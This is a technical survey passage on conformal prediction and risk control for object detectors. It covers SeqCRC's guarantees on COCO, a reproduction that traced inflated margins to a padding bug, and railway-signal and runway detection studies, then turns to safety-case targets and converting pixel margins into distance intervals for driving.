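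The threshold set in the second step must also keep enough boxes for the fourth step to succeed. If it deleted too many, even the widest margin might not bring the location loss within its budget. SeqCRC therefore checks three average losses when it sets the threshold: the loss for missing boxes, the location loss with the widest margin and the label loss with every label included. The largest of the three must meet α_cnf. When the maximum loss is 1, the location and label budgets must each be at least α_cnf + 1/(n+1). With α_cnf = 0.02 and budgets of 0.05 for location and labels, this requires at least 33 calibration images.

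### How the losses and budgets combine

The proof requires that no loss increases when a lower threshold admits more boxes. The location and label losses can violate this requirement because a new box may change the matching. Suppose a pedestrian is matched to a well-placed box with an uncertain label. A lower threshold may admit a badly placed box with a confident "pedestrian" label. If the matching rule gives weight to labels, it may match the pedestrian to the new box instead, which increases the location loss even though the original box is still there.

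SeqCRC therefore uses the repair described earlier, replacing each loss with its highest value at that setting or any more cautious one. After the repair, boxes with scores close to zero can produce very high losses and so very wide margins. Andéol and colleagues avoid much of this widening by discarding scores below 0.001, a limit they set without using the data.

The combined guarantee for location and labels applies to the larger of an image's two losses. The larger of two non-negative numbers is never more than their sum, so budgets of 5% each give a joint budget of 10%. Including the threshold's own 2% budget would raise it to 12%. A team can divide the total unevenly, for instance if location matters more than labels, but must do so before seeing the calibration data.

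The threshold's guarantee also requires that the lowest permitted threshold bring the loss for missing boxes within its allowed limit on every image. An image with many more objects than proposed boxes would break this condition. The guarantees for location and labels don't depend on it.

### What each loss permits

In this example, an image shows four pedestrians and the detector keeps three boxes. After widening, the boxes fully contain three of the pedestrians and 90% of the fourth's area. The table gives the image's loss under five definitions from Andéol and colleagues, and what an average loss of 5% would allow under each. For the whole-box loss, the user chooses what share of an image's objects must be fully covered, and the example requires all of them.

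| Loss | Value in the example | What an average of 5% allows |
|---|---|---|
| Box count | 1 | Too few boxes in 5% of images, by any number |
| Box-count recall | 0.25 | A shortfall in boxes averaging 5% of the objects in an image |
| Whole box | 1 | Too few fully covered objects in 5% of images |
| Share of boxes | 0.25 | An average of 5% of the objects in an image not fully covered, by any amount |
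| Share of pixels | 0.025 | An average of 5% of the objects' area outside their boxes |

The first two losses apply to the threshold and the other three to the margin. The label loss is the share of objects whose true class is not in the matched box's label set.

The two count losses ignore where the boxes are. If a detector misses a pedestrian but draws a box around a lamp post, the number of boxes is right and the loss is zero. Andéol and colleagues describe alternatives that require a box near each object, but found these unnecessary for their detectors and images.

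The location loss does include the missed pedestrian. Every true object must be matched to a predicted box, and several objects may share one, so the pedestrian might be matched to a neighbour's box or the one around the lamp post. The margin must then be wide enough that the enlarged boxes contain enough such pedestrians to meet the budget. SeqCRC can therefore meet a 5% budget even when more than 5% of objects have no good box from the detector, because a large enough box contains any object. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, count an object as found only if a box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5.

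A SeqCRC guarantee can therefore hold when one large box surrounds a group of people. That may be enough for a vehicle that has to avoid the area, but not for one that has to predict where each person will walk.

### The COCO experiment

Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on the 5,000 images of COCO's validation split, using half for calibration and half for testing. They used two detectors, DETR and YOLOv8, and hundreds of combinations of losses, matching rules, margins and label sets. They caution that using the validation split may violate the method's assumptions, because the split may not be independent of how developers selected the detectors. Reusing validation data in this way is common when no other labelled data are available.

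With a joint budget of 10%, DETR kept an average of 26.4 boxes per image under the box-count loss and 18.9 under box-count recall. COCO validation images contain about seven labelled objects on average, so the box-count loss, the stricter of the two, left about 19 more boxes than objects. Both measured losses were 1.9%, just inside the 2% budget. The joint loss for location and labels was between 7.9% and 10.0% in all DETR settings with the 10% joint budget, so adding the two budgets was sometimes more cautious than necessary.

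The paper measures how much the margins enlarge the boxes using stretch, the square root of the ratio of the widened box's area to the original area. A stretch of 1.5 corresponds to a box 50% wider and 50% taller. The table gives DETR's stretch when each object is matched to the box that needs the smallest margin to contain it.

| Location loss | Same margin in pixels for every box | Margin proportional to box size |
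|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 1.63 | 1.06 |
| Share of boxes | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| Share of pixels | 1.09 | 1.00 |

Andéol and colleagues conclude that the pixel loss gives much smaller boxes but a slightly weaker guarantee. The full results support this for fixed margins, but with proportional margins the reduction is only about 6%. Fixed margins do worse because they stretch small boxes far more than large ones.

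### The effect of matching

The choice of matching rule had a far larger effect. In the paper's best results for each rule, the average label set ranged from 1.0 to 46.8 of COCO's 80 classes. The next table compares the rules under the same settings: DETR, a joint budget of 10%, the share-of-boxes loss, proportional margins and adaptive label sets.

| Rule for matching objects to boxes | Stretch | Labels per box |
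|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin needed to contain the object | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the object's true class | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted mixture of these two | 1.24 | 12.5 |
| Generalised IoU, a measure of overlap that also compares separate boxes | 30.1 | 45.7 |

Matching by position alone may pair a person on a sofa with the sofa's box. The location loss is then small, but the label set has to include "person" for a box that the detector classifies as a sofa. Enough such pairs can force the sets to contain dozens of labels. Matching by class may instead pair the person with a confident "person" box on the other side of the image, which would need an enormous margin to contain them. Andéol and colleagues attribute the poor results of generalised IoU to its weak connection with the losses that SeqCRC controls.

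The mixture is a compromise, but 12.5 possible labels per box would be of little use to a driving system. (The paper's summary gives 8.7 for this rule, but none of its full DETR results at this budget is below 12.3.) With a joint budget of 20%, the mixture's label sets averaged about one label, and the stretch was 1.04. A team that can tolerate twice the loss may therefore get a far more informative output.

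Many combinations gave boxes as large as the image or sets with dozens of labels. Andéol and colleagues describe the distribution of sizes as heavy-tailed. Their summary results show the best combinations, so a team that picked a loss and a matching rule without testing them first could do much worse. The proof doesn't allow for trying many combinations on the calibration images and keeping the best. Comparing them on a separate set of images would avoid this problem.

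Labelling errors can also enlarge the output. COCO's annotators sometimes boxed books individually and sometimes as a block, and they labelled one statue as a person. If a detector doesn't reproduce these labels, calibration counts its sensible answers as errors. At low loss budgets, the margins or label sets have to grow to accommodate them.

### A rerun with different margins

In the original experiment, DETR and YOLOv8 appeared to have opposite strengths. With a joint budget of 20%, YOLOv8 kept 10.1 boxes per image under box-count recall, compared with 14.4 for DETR. But YOLOv8's best stretch under the share-of-boxes loss was 3.94, compared with 1.32 for DETR. Andéol and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off between the number of boxes and their size.

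Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the YOLOv8 settings with the official code and a joint budget of 10%. The numbers of boxes were close to the originals, at 11.5 instead of 11.7 for box-count recall and 18.0 instead of 18.9 for the box-count loss. The margins were smaller in every setting and much smaller in three, where the stretch fell from 3.87 to 1.30, from 4.54 to 1.24 and from 6.12 to 2.56.

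They trace the difference to a probable software fault. When the code processes images of different sizes together, it pads them to a common size but doesn't remove the padding when it converts the boxes back to image coordinates, so the boxes end up far from the objects. Processing eight images at a time instead of one reduced YOLOv8's average precision, a standard accuracy score out of 100, from 45.1 to 10.7. It also raised the stretch in one setting from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54.

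That last test used one setting and only 300 images each for calibration and testing, and the original paper does not state how many images its code processed at once. The explanation is therefore likely but unconfirmed. If it is correct, the code caused much of the apparent trade-off between the detectors.

The joint loss stayed within its 10% limit in the original and repeated runs of all four settings. Conformal calibration had compensated for misplaced boxes by widening them, as the theory predicts, so the fault was visible in the unusually wide margins but not in the loss.

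### Certifying a limit on false alarms

SeqCRC guarantees that few objects are missed but does not limit false alarms. In one COCO image, for example, the detector labelled the moon a kite, and no loss penalised the extra box. Andéol and colleagues report that the repair they use for the other losses generally fails for precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, because even the smallest value of the repaired loss is too large.

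*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not require a loss that moves in only one direction. It starts with a list of candidate settings, each of which may combine a threshold, a margin and a label cut-off. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the true average loss exceeds α. The p-value bounds the probability of a calibration loss as low as the one observed if that hypothesis were true. The method accepts a candidate if its p-value is small enough after correcting for the number of tests.

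Suppose a team has 1,000 calibration images, 20 candidate settings and a loss limit of 10%, and accepts a 10% chance of certifying at least one setting whose true loss exceeds the limit. With a Bonferroni correction, a setting passes if its p-value is at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. A setting with a measured loss of 7% passes because its p-value is below 0.004, but one with a measured loss of 8% fails because its p-value is about 0.05.

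The team can gain power by fixing the order of the tests before seeing the calibration data, for instance from the most cautious setting to the least. It then tests each candidate at the full 0.1 level and stops at the first failure. The candidate with an 8% loss would pass if every earlier candidate had passed.

With probability at least 90%, every accepted setting meets the limit. The team can therefore use the same calibration data to choose the accepted setting with the fewest false alarms. It can also test a limit on false alarms directly. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of limiting the false-discovery rate, the average share of predicted labels that are wrong. If no candidate passes, Learn then Test returns no setting.

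In their detection experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues simultaneously controlled the share of objects found, the overlap between predicted and true outlines, and the coverage of the label sets. Predictions that matched no true object counted as errors. All three guarantees held, but the results for objects found and overlap were conservative, meaning the detector did better than required. Exceeding the requirements in this way can involve more cautious settings than necessary.

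### Guarantees for each stage of a detector

In *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, Li, Park and colleagues (2022) separately calibrate each stage of one detector, Faster R-CNN. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, the second estimates whether a given class is present, and the third locates the object. Each stage gets a threshold with a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, the two-parameter guarantee described earlier, where δ is the tolerated chance of an unlucky calibration set.

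The error limits add up across the stages. An object missing from the proposals can cause both later stages to fail, so Li and colleagues include the proposal limit in the limit for each later stage. The limit for the whole detector is therefore the presence limit plus the location limit plus twice the proposal limit. If each stage has a limit of 5%, the total is 20%. The proposal failure is the same event in both later stages, so counting it once should be enough and would give a total of 15%.

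On COCO, with a total limit of 20% and δ = 0.00001, the measured errors of each stage and of the complete detector were below their targets. Such a small δ depends on the calibration examples being independent, which is hard to satisfy when several objects come from one photograph. The matching rule was also lenient because it accepted any IoU above 0.25. A predicted box 40 pixels wide could be almost 24 pixels off to one side and still count as correct.

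This guarantee also permits false positives. For tracking, Li and colleagues added a set of possible links between objects in consecutive frames and tested the system on the video data set MOT-17. They compared it with simple rules that keep between one and five of the highest-scoring boxes. Their method always met the required error rate and produced fewer false positives than the simple rules that also met it.

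## Tests on railway-signal and runway images

Researchers from the French railway company SNCF, Airbus and several research institutes have tested conformal margins on images from two tasks: detecting trackside signals from a train and detecting a runway from an aircraft. In both tasks, the next processing step needs something specific from each box, whereas no particular machine depends on the boxes that a detector draws in COCO photographs.

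### Railway signals from the driver's view

High-speed lines display signals inside the cab, but that equipment costs too much to install across the whole network, so drivers on secondary lines read lights beside the track. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* adds outer margins to bounding boxes as a step towards automating this task. In the automated system, a detector locates each light, and later steps check the location and read the signal.

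The researchers used 41 online videos, each about an hour and a half long, filmed from the driver's position on French lines. They extracted 3,414 images of 1,280 by 720 pixels, in varied weather and light, with 3,508 labelled signals. To select the images, they ran an existing detector with a low confidence threshold and kept detections at least five seconds apart. They then labelled every visible signal by hand. This method left out frames in which the detector found nothing, so signals that are hard to detect may be rarer in the data than on the track.

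The experiments split the collection by image, and the study does not mention holding out whole lines. The measured coverage may therefore apply only to new images from the same 41 lines. If each line counted as one example, the lowest miss rate that all 41 could support would be 1/42, or 2.4%.

### Detected signals and all signals

The study compared YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet, which starts from random boxes and refines them step by step. The researchers also fine-tuned YOLOv5m and DETR on 1,414 of the railway images, leaving 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. All guarantees used α = 0.1, and every detector discarded boxes with a confidence score below 0.3.

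The box-wise guarantee covers only signals that the detector found with an IoU of at least 0.3. For 90% of these, the widened box should contain the whole signal. The two image-wise guarantees also count missed signals. The first is that, on average, at most 10% of an image's signals are not entirely inside the widened boxes. The second is that, on average, at most 10% of the signals' area in an image is outside the boxes. The table gives the stretch (the square root of the factor by which box area grows) for margins of a fixed number of pixels. The box-wise columns use the largest of a box's four errors as the score.

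| Detector | Average precision | Box-wise coverage | Box-wise stretch | Stretch for whole signals, image-wise | Stretch for signal area, image-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 23 | 93% | 1.35 | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| DETR | 29 | 99% | 1.81 | Unattainable | Unattainable |
| DiffusionDet | 45 | 92% | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 36 | 94% | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
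| DETR, fine-tuned | 42 | 95% | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

YOLOv5m had the smallest box-wise stretch because it output few boxes, most of them accurate, and the signals it missed did not count. When missed signals were counted, the fine-tuned version needed by far the largest margins. A signal box of 20 by 40 pixels, enlarged by a factor of 13 in both directions, would measure about 260 by 520 pixels. It could easily include signals for neighbouring tracks, and the next step would then have to work out which light applies to the train.

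Without fine-tuning, YOLOv5m and DETR could not meet the image-wise target because they produced no box in too many images with signals. DiffusionDet met the target with moderate margins, especially for signal area. However, the area guarantee allows a tenth of the signal area to lie outside the boxes on average, and that tenth could include the lit lamp.

Measured image-wise losses were close to the 10% limit for DiffusionDet and YOLOv5m, at 9% or 10%, and reached 12% for fine-tuned DETR. With 1,000 test images, DETR's two-point excess could be due to chance. Its box-wise coverage of 99% is harder to explain. The researchers attribute excess coverage to the Bonferroni correction, but the largest-error score does not use that correction.

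They also tried a stricter image-wise rule, under which 90% of images must have at least 75% of their signals fully covered. With fixed margins, the stretch ranged from 7.7 to 26. One distant missed signal can cause stretch this large, because if an image can't reach 75% without that signal, the nearest box has to grow to cover it. The researchers call the resulting boxes unusable in practice.

### Calibrating the whole signal detector

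The 2023 study fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 and calibrated only the margins. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) applied the SeqCRC method of Andéol and colleagues to railway signals. SeqCRC calibrates the threshold, the margins and the label sets together.

Calibrating the threshold could fix the two detectors' failure without fine-tuning them, if they propose low-scoring boxes near the signals they missed. The margin would then no longer have to extend a neighbouring box to reach those signals.

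Labeling a signal correctly matters as much as locating it, since a train is in danger if its detector locates a red light perfectly but labels it green. A label set can represent uncertainty about the signal, and if the set contains both a stop and a proceed signal, the train can brake. The guarantee limits how often the true label is missing from the set but not how often the train brakes unnecessarily, so the method is useful only if most sets are small.

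### Boxes that must contain the whole runway

In a camera-based landing system, a detector first finds the runway and crops the image around it. A second model locates the runway's corners in the crop, and a geometric calculation then gives the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation). The crop has to contain the whole runway, because the pose becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. It also has to be tight, because resizing a loose crop makes the corner positions less accurate.

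Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, calibrated margins for the first step. They used LARD, a public collection of images of runways seen from approaching aircraft, with one labelled runway per image. They fine-tuned small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on 11,546 synthetic images. The test set had 2,315 synthetic and real images, and the conformal experiments used 20% of them, or about 463.

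The coverage target was only 70%. With the Bonferroni correction, each edge could miss in 7.5% of cases, which would give 73.2% coverage of whole runways if the four errors were independent. Measured coverage was slightly higher.

| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin per side | Stretch | mAP | C-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, no margin | – | – | – | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 1.16 | 92.7 | 56.9 |
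| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 1.13 | 96.2 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, no margin | – | – | – | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.13 | 95.1 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.11 | 96.7 | 52.7 |

With about 463 images, each coverage figure has a standard deviation of two percentage points from chance, so the table does not show which variant covers best. Proportional margins were larger in pixels but had a smaller stretch, because they add the most pixels to runways that already fill much of the image. Zouzou and colleagues interpret larger margins as lower confidence in the detector, but the fixed and proportional variants widen the same predictions, so the difference between their margins does not come from the detector.

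The boxes grew by only 11% to 16% in width and height. But a 70% target allows three in ten crops to cut off part of the runway, and the study does not report how much the boxes would grow at a 90% or 99% target. The coverage figures also combine real and synthetic images, so coverage on real images alone could be lower.

### What conformal mean average precision rewards

The last two columns of the table compare a standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), with one that Zouzou and colleagues designed for landing. mAP is calculated from a detector's boxes, ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. In its usual form, a box is correct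 if its IoU with a true object of the same class is at least 0.5.

Conformal mean average precision (C-mAP) adds to mean average precision (mAP) the requirement that the predicted box contain the whole object. Detectors without margins almost always fail this requirement. If each edge were equally likely to fall inside or outside the true edge, and the four edges were independent, only one box in 16 would contain the whole runway. This explains how YOLOv6 can score 98.1 on mAP and 1.3 on C-mAP.

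Zouzou and colleagues attribute C-mAP scores below 70 for widened boxes to the 30% of boxes that may fail to contain the runway. The scores are close to the square of coverage. Suppose each image has one runway and one predicted box, a share c of the boxes counts as correct, and confidence is unrelated to which ones are correct. As boxes are added in order of confidence, precision stays near c and recall rises to c, so the area under the precision-recall curve is about c². For 77.1% coverage this gives 59, and the measured score was 56.9. Part of the difference is probably due to widened boxes that fall below the IoU limit. On such data, C-mAP adds little to the coverage figure until boxes become too large.

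That limit allows a box containing the whole runway to be up to twice as large as the runway, because its IoU is the runway's area divided by the box's area. C-mAP therefore penalizes very loose boxes but does not distinguish a box with 5% extra area from one with 90%. A landing system that is sensitive to loose boxes would need a stricter IoU limit.

### An integrity check during the approach

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the next step of the same task without using conformal prediction. Its network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop and predicts the image positions of the four runway corners, with a standard deviation for each coordinate. The researchers also used LARD and chose crops certain to contain the whole runway. Their results therefore assume that the detection step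 has succeeded, which the margins of Zouzou and colleagues are meant to ensure.

The average error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The standard deviations were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest raising them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The standard deviations change from image to image, unlike a fixed conformal margin, but they come with no guarantee. The researchers also warn that a network can be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar images.

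The system therefore checks each prediction against the known shape of the runway. The method adapts receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal.

1. Find the aircraft pose that best explains the four predicted corners.
2. Calculate where the corners would appear in the image from that pose.
3. Divide each difference from the prediction by its predicted standard deviation, square the results and add them up, after a correction for the fitted pose.
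4. Reject the prediction if the sum exceeds a threshold.

(The algorithm printed in the paper has the final comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

Four corners give eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, so the check has two degrees of freedom. If the errors are Gaussian with the predicted standard deviations, the sum follows the corresponding chi-squared distribution, and a threshold of 9.21 rejects 1% of good predictions. If the true standard deviations are 20% larger than predicted, the same threshold rejects about 4%. Valentin and colleagues prefer to predict slightly too large a standard deviation, although by their analysis this lets more faults pass.

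The check was tested on a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft pose fits the resulting shape, and the sums were clearly separated from those of normal predictions. The fault was artificial and large, so the test does not show how small an error the check can detect. The check also fails if all four corners shift together, because a slightly different pose then fits them perfectly and the system accepts the wrong position.

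In flight, conformal margins cover the true runway box at a rate chosen in advance, over images like those in the calibration set, but they do not flag individual wrong boxes. If the detector marks a road instead of the runway, the method still adds a margin around the road. The integrity check can reject that prediction if its shape does not fit, but it does not give the rate of undetected faults, and its false-alarm rate depends on the Gaussian assumption. A team could remove that assumption by setting the threshold from the sums on calibration images, as split conformal prediction does with errors, but Valentin and colleagues did not test this.

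### What coverage contributes to a safety case

Andéol and Masséna call conformal prediction an ideal tool for certification, and Zouzou and colleagues describe their results as "paving the way" for it. They argue that the method gives any existing detector a formal error rate with little extra computation. The 2023 railway study adds that engineers can compare detectors by the margin each needs to meet an operational requirement. None of the three papers reports that a regulator has accepted a coverage guarantee as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

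EPSF, the French rail safety authority, published its position in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), which it presents as initial thoughts from an organisation without expertise in machine learning. At that time, neither the European interoperability specifications nor the French national rules contained any requirements for machine learning. General risk rules still apply, including a 2013 EU regulation that sets a target of one failure per billion operating hours for failures that could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and one per 10 million hours for those that could directly cause a critical accident. EPSF cites a model that reads trackside signals for a driverless train as an example of one directly involved in a safety function.

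A coverage figure counts failures per signal or per image, so it must be converted into failures per hour to compare it with the safety target. The 41 railway videos contain about 57 labelled signals per hour of footage. At that rate, a 10% miss rate means nearly six misses an hour. If every miss caused a catastrophe, meeting the target would require a miss rate of about 1 in 57 billion. EPSF applies the target to the whole system, not just the model, so a safety case can also take into account the train's other protections and the many frames in which each signal appears.

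Less demanding targets are under discussion. The EU regulation allows a weaker target if the applicant shows that the existing level of safety will be maintained. Thomas and Conrad (2025) review the debate in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* and mention an assumed human error rate of one per 1,000 hours, which they consider simplistic. At 57 signals an hour, this would be 1 miss in 57,000 signals, and conformal calibration would need at least about 1,000 hours of footage with independent signals. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate for train perception, a target that a conformal guarantee could meet.

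However, a demand is a whole approach to a signal, not a single image. A system that misses one frame in ten may still find every signal in time, or it may miss one signal in ten for the entire approach. To support a target per demand, a team would have to calibrate on complete approaches, with one score for each.

The figure also needs a description of the conditions it applies to. Thomas and Conrad recommend dividing a system's permitted operating conditions into many narrow sets, checking that the data represent each set, and testing each separately. One set could be rainy nights with the signal half hidden by leaves. The railway study included varied weather and light but reported only one average per detector.

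Aviation guidance was more developed but incomplete. According to Thomas and Conrad, ED-324, the planned industry standard for certifying AI in aircraft, had not been published as of January 2025. Valentin and colleagues refer to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and say that their methods address only a fraction of the overall requirements. They also call for further validation on real images.

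The 2023 railway study similarly concludes that its own method, conformal prediction, is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels alone. It adds that long-term use would require guarantees for data that change over time.

Another design makes the safety case depend less on the learned model. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, by the engineering company CLEARSY, describes a study for the International Union of Railways in which a learned model proposes where the track is clear and a separate controller checks the proposal against rules for gauge, parallel rails and curvature. Safety then rests on the controller alone. The model's coverage would mainly affect how often the controller rejects a proposal and the train has to slow down or stop. A signal's colour has no comparable geometry to check, so a signal reader would need another independent source,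 such as a map of signal positions or a radio message from the track.

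## Distance estimates with intervals in metres

The box margins in the previous three sections are in pixels, but braking software needs a distance in metres. Converting pixels to metres can lose coverage. Even when it doesn't, the same pixel error causes a much larger distance error for objects far from the car than for those near it.

### From pixels to metres

Objects look smaller the farther away they are. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, an object of real height H whose box is h pixels high is at a distance of

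Z = fH/h.

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian height H of 1.7 m, a box 34 pixels high gives a distance Z of 50 m, and a box 85 pixels high gives 20 m. If a conformal margin of 4 pixels covers the true box height for 90% of pedestrians, the distance interval is 44.7 to 56.7 m for the small box and 19.1 to 21.0 m for the large one. One pixel of error changes the distance by about Z²/(fH), which is 1.5 m at 50 m and 0.24 m at 20 m.

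The distance interval has the same coverage as the pixel interval because each height corresponds to exactly one distance. The true height is between 30 and 38 pixels exactly when the true distance is between 44.7 and 56.7 m. This holds only if H is correct. A child 1.2 m tall with a box of 34 pixels is only 35.3 m away, far outside the interval, even if the box is perfect. A parked car that hides a pedestrian's legs causes the same kind of error by shortening the box.

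A range for H can allow for such differences. With H between 1.5 and 1.9 m, the interval for the small box widens to 39.5–63.3 m. If the range contains the true height of 95% of pedestrians and the pixel interval is right for 90%, both are right for at least 85%. Alternatively, engineers can calibrate directly on measured distances, so the errors already include the variation in height. The calibration pedestrians must then resemble those the car will meet, and they may not if the car drives near a primary school.

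*Telescope* (2026), a study of long-range object detection, uses the height formula to estimate the distances of objects up to 1 km away, where laser and radar measurements are often missing. It assumes an average height for each class and a focal length of 3,304 pixels. At 1 km, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 5.6 pixels high, and an error of one pixel changes the estimate to 849 or 1,217 m. Calibrating a detector against these estimates would measure its agreement with the formula, not its error in metres.

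Margins designed for whole boxes can also be far too wide for estimating distance. In the BDD100k experiment of Timans and colleagues, the fixed-margin interval for an edge was 51.5 pixels wide on average. If the top and bottom edges of an 85-pixel box both had intervals that wide, the true height could be anywhere from 33.5 to 136.5 pixels, and the distance from 12.5 to 50.7 m. For a 34-pixel box, the distance would have no upper limit. Calibrating the error in height directly would give a narrower interval, because it needs one score instead of four and errors on the two edges can partly cancel.

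Two cameras side by side avoid the need for a known height. The horizontal shift of an object between the two images, the disparity d, gives its distance as Z = fb/d, where b is the spacing of the cameras. Engineers can measure b when they install the cameras, so an interval for the disparity converts to metres without any assumption about the object. The distance error still grows with the square of the distance. With f = 1,000 pixels and b = 0.5 m, one pixel of disparity error changes the distance estimate by about 0.8 m at 20 m and 5 m at 50 m. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (Haroon, Fleming and Li, 2026) uses the same relation for a depth sensor that combines a camera with a projector.

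A neural network can also estimate the depth of every pixel from a single image. With this method, no formula converts an error in pixels into an error in metres, so calibration has to use measured depths.

### Margins that grow with distance

A constant margin in metres reduces coverage far from the car. Suppose, for example, that half of the pedestrians appear at 20 m and half at 50 m, and that the errors in box height are Gaussian, with 90% of them within 4 pixels at both distances. The table shows the intervals that three scores would give with a 90% coverage target.

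| Score | Interval at 20 m | Coverage at 20 m | Interval at 50 m | Coverage at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in metres | 15.4–24.6 m | almost 100% | 45.4–54.6 m | 80% |
| Error as a share of the predicted distance | 18.2–21.8 m | almost 100% | 45.4–54.6 m | 80% |
| Error in 1/Z | 19.1–21.0 m | 90% | 44.7–56.7 m | 90% |

Using the relative error as the score makes the near interval much narrower but does not improve coverage at 50 m, because the distance error caused by a pixel error grows with the square of the distance, not in proportion to it. The score |1/y − 1/Z|, where y is the true distance and Z the predicted one, matches this growth. Beyond 425 m, where a pedestrian's box is less than 4 pixels high, it gives an interval with no upper end, which is sensible at the limit of the camera's resolution.

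Relative error is the better choice when the main uncertainty is the object's real height. A 10% error in height causes a 10% error in distance. At 20 m this is 2 m, twice the effect of the 4-pixel margin, and at 50 m the two effects are about equal. A score scaled by an estimated spread can account for both, as well as blur or darkness, if the estimate responds to them.

Engineers can set a separate margin for each band of distance without modelling how errors grow with distance. If they sort the examples by predicted distance, coverage holds across the objects the system places in each band. Coverage can still be low for pedestrians who are actually close, because a pedestrian at 25 m whom the system places at 50 m is counted in the far band.

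Sorting by true distance solves this, but the interval then includes each candidate distance that lies within its own band's margin of the prediction. With margins of 1 m below 30 m and 6 m above it, a prediction of 29 m gives an interval from 28 to 35 m. The interval extends farther upwards because a pedestrian beyond 30 m could easily have received the same prediction.

### Learned uncertainty on road images

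Scaling by a learned spread works only if the spread grows in proportion to the errors. *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested this on the KITTI driving images with networks that learn depth from stereo pairs or video, without measured distances. One of these networks, MonoProb, outputs a depth and a standard deviation in metres for every pixel.

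Kim and Huang divided the actual errors by the predicted standard deviations, which gives a ratio of 1 when the standard deviations are right. The ratio for MonoProb was 1.94 over all pixels and more than 3 in the nearest of 20 depth bands. The overall ratio ranged from 0.6 to 6 across all the uncertainty estimates they tested.

They first corrected the standard deviations with a single constant, as q does in a conformal step with a scaled score. This left the differences between near and far unchanged. If the errors were Gaussian, a nominal 90% interval would have at most 71% coverage in the nearest band after dividing out the factor of 1.94. This scaled margin would be too narrow near the car, where it has the least time to react, whereas a constant margin in metres is too cautious there.

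A single constant failed because the errors rose only 5.5-fold when the predicted standard deviations rose tenfold. Kim and Huang therefore retrained the network to predict a large standard deviation wherever its depth disagreed with that of a second network of a different design. The ratio in the nearest band became 0.96. With the best possible constant correction, the ratio's average deviation from 1 across the 20 bands fell from 19.4% to 4.8%. Two other networks improved less.

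The method also estimates the constant without distance labels, by comparing the network's depth with depth from a stereo pair. For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates, the result was within 8% of the constant from laser measurements. Stereo depth could also provide conformal calibration data, but the guarantee would then apply to the stereo depth, not the true distance. The tests rescaled each image's depths to match the laser measurements, which removed errors in overall scale that would remain in a car.

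### When only overestimates are dangerous

A car may brake unnecessarily if it underestimates the distance to a pedestrian, and too late if it overestimates it. As with outer boxes, a signed score gives a one-sided bound. With the score f(x) − y, the true distance y is at least f(x) − q at the chosen rate, and all the misses are overestimates.

A one-sided bound makes the lower limit less cautious for the same coverage. In the Gaussian example, a two-sided interval needs a margin of 4 pixels on each side, but a one-sided bound needs only 3.1, which raises the lower limit for the pedestrian at 50 m from 44.7 to 45.8 m. A system that must also avoid needless braking, for instance with another vehicle close behind, still needs an upper limit.

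A one-sided bound limits the error rate across all objects, but safety may depend more on the error rate among those the planner treats as far enough away. Suppose a system checks 1,000 pedestrians and declares the path clear for the 200 whose lower limit is above 30 m. At a 10% miss rate, about 100 pedestrians could be closer than their lower limits. In the worst case, all of them are among the 200, so half of the "clear" decisions could be wrong.

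Conformal selection tests whether each value exceeds a threshold and limits the expected proportion of wrong selections. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extended it to ranges such as "between 10 and 30 m". In one simulation with a limit of 30%, 28.7% of the method's selections were wrong, compared with 37.7% when two separate one-sided tests were combined. The paper's depth test used indoor photographs with one depth value per image, so it gives no evidence about road scenes.

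### Adaptive cruise control with distance intervals

Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, used a conformal distance interval to control a simulated car. The car follows another vehicle at a set speed and must stay at least 10 m behind it. Two front cameras provide stereo images of 224 by 224 pixels. Neural networks estimate the gap between the bumpers from both images without explicitly calculating disparity.

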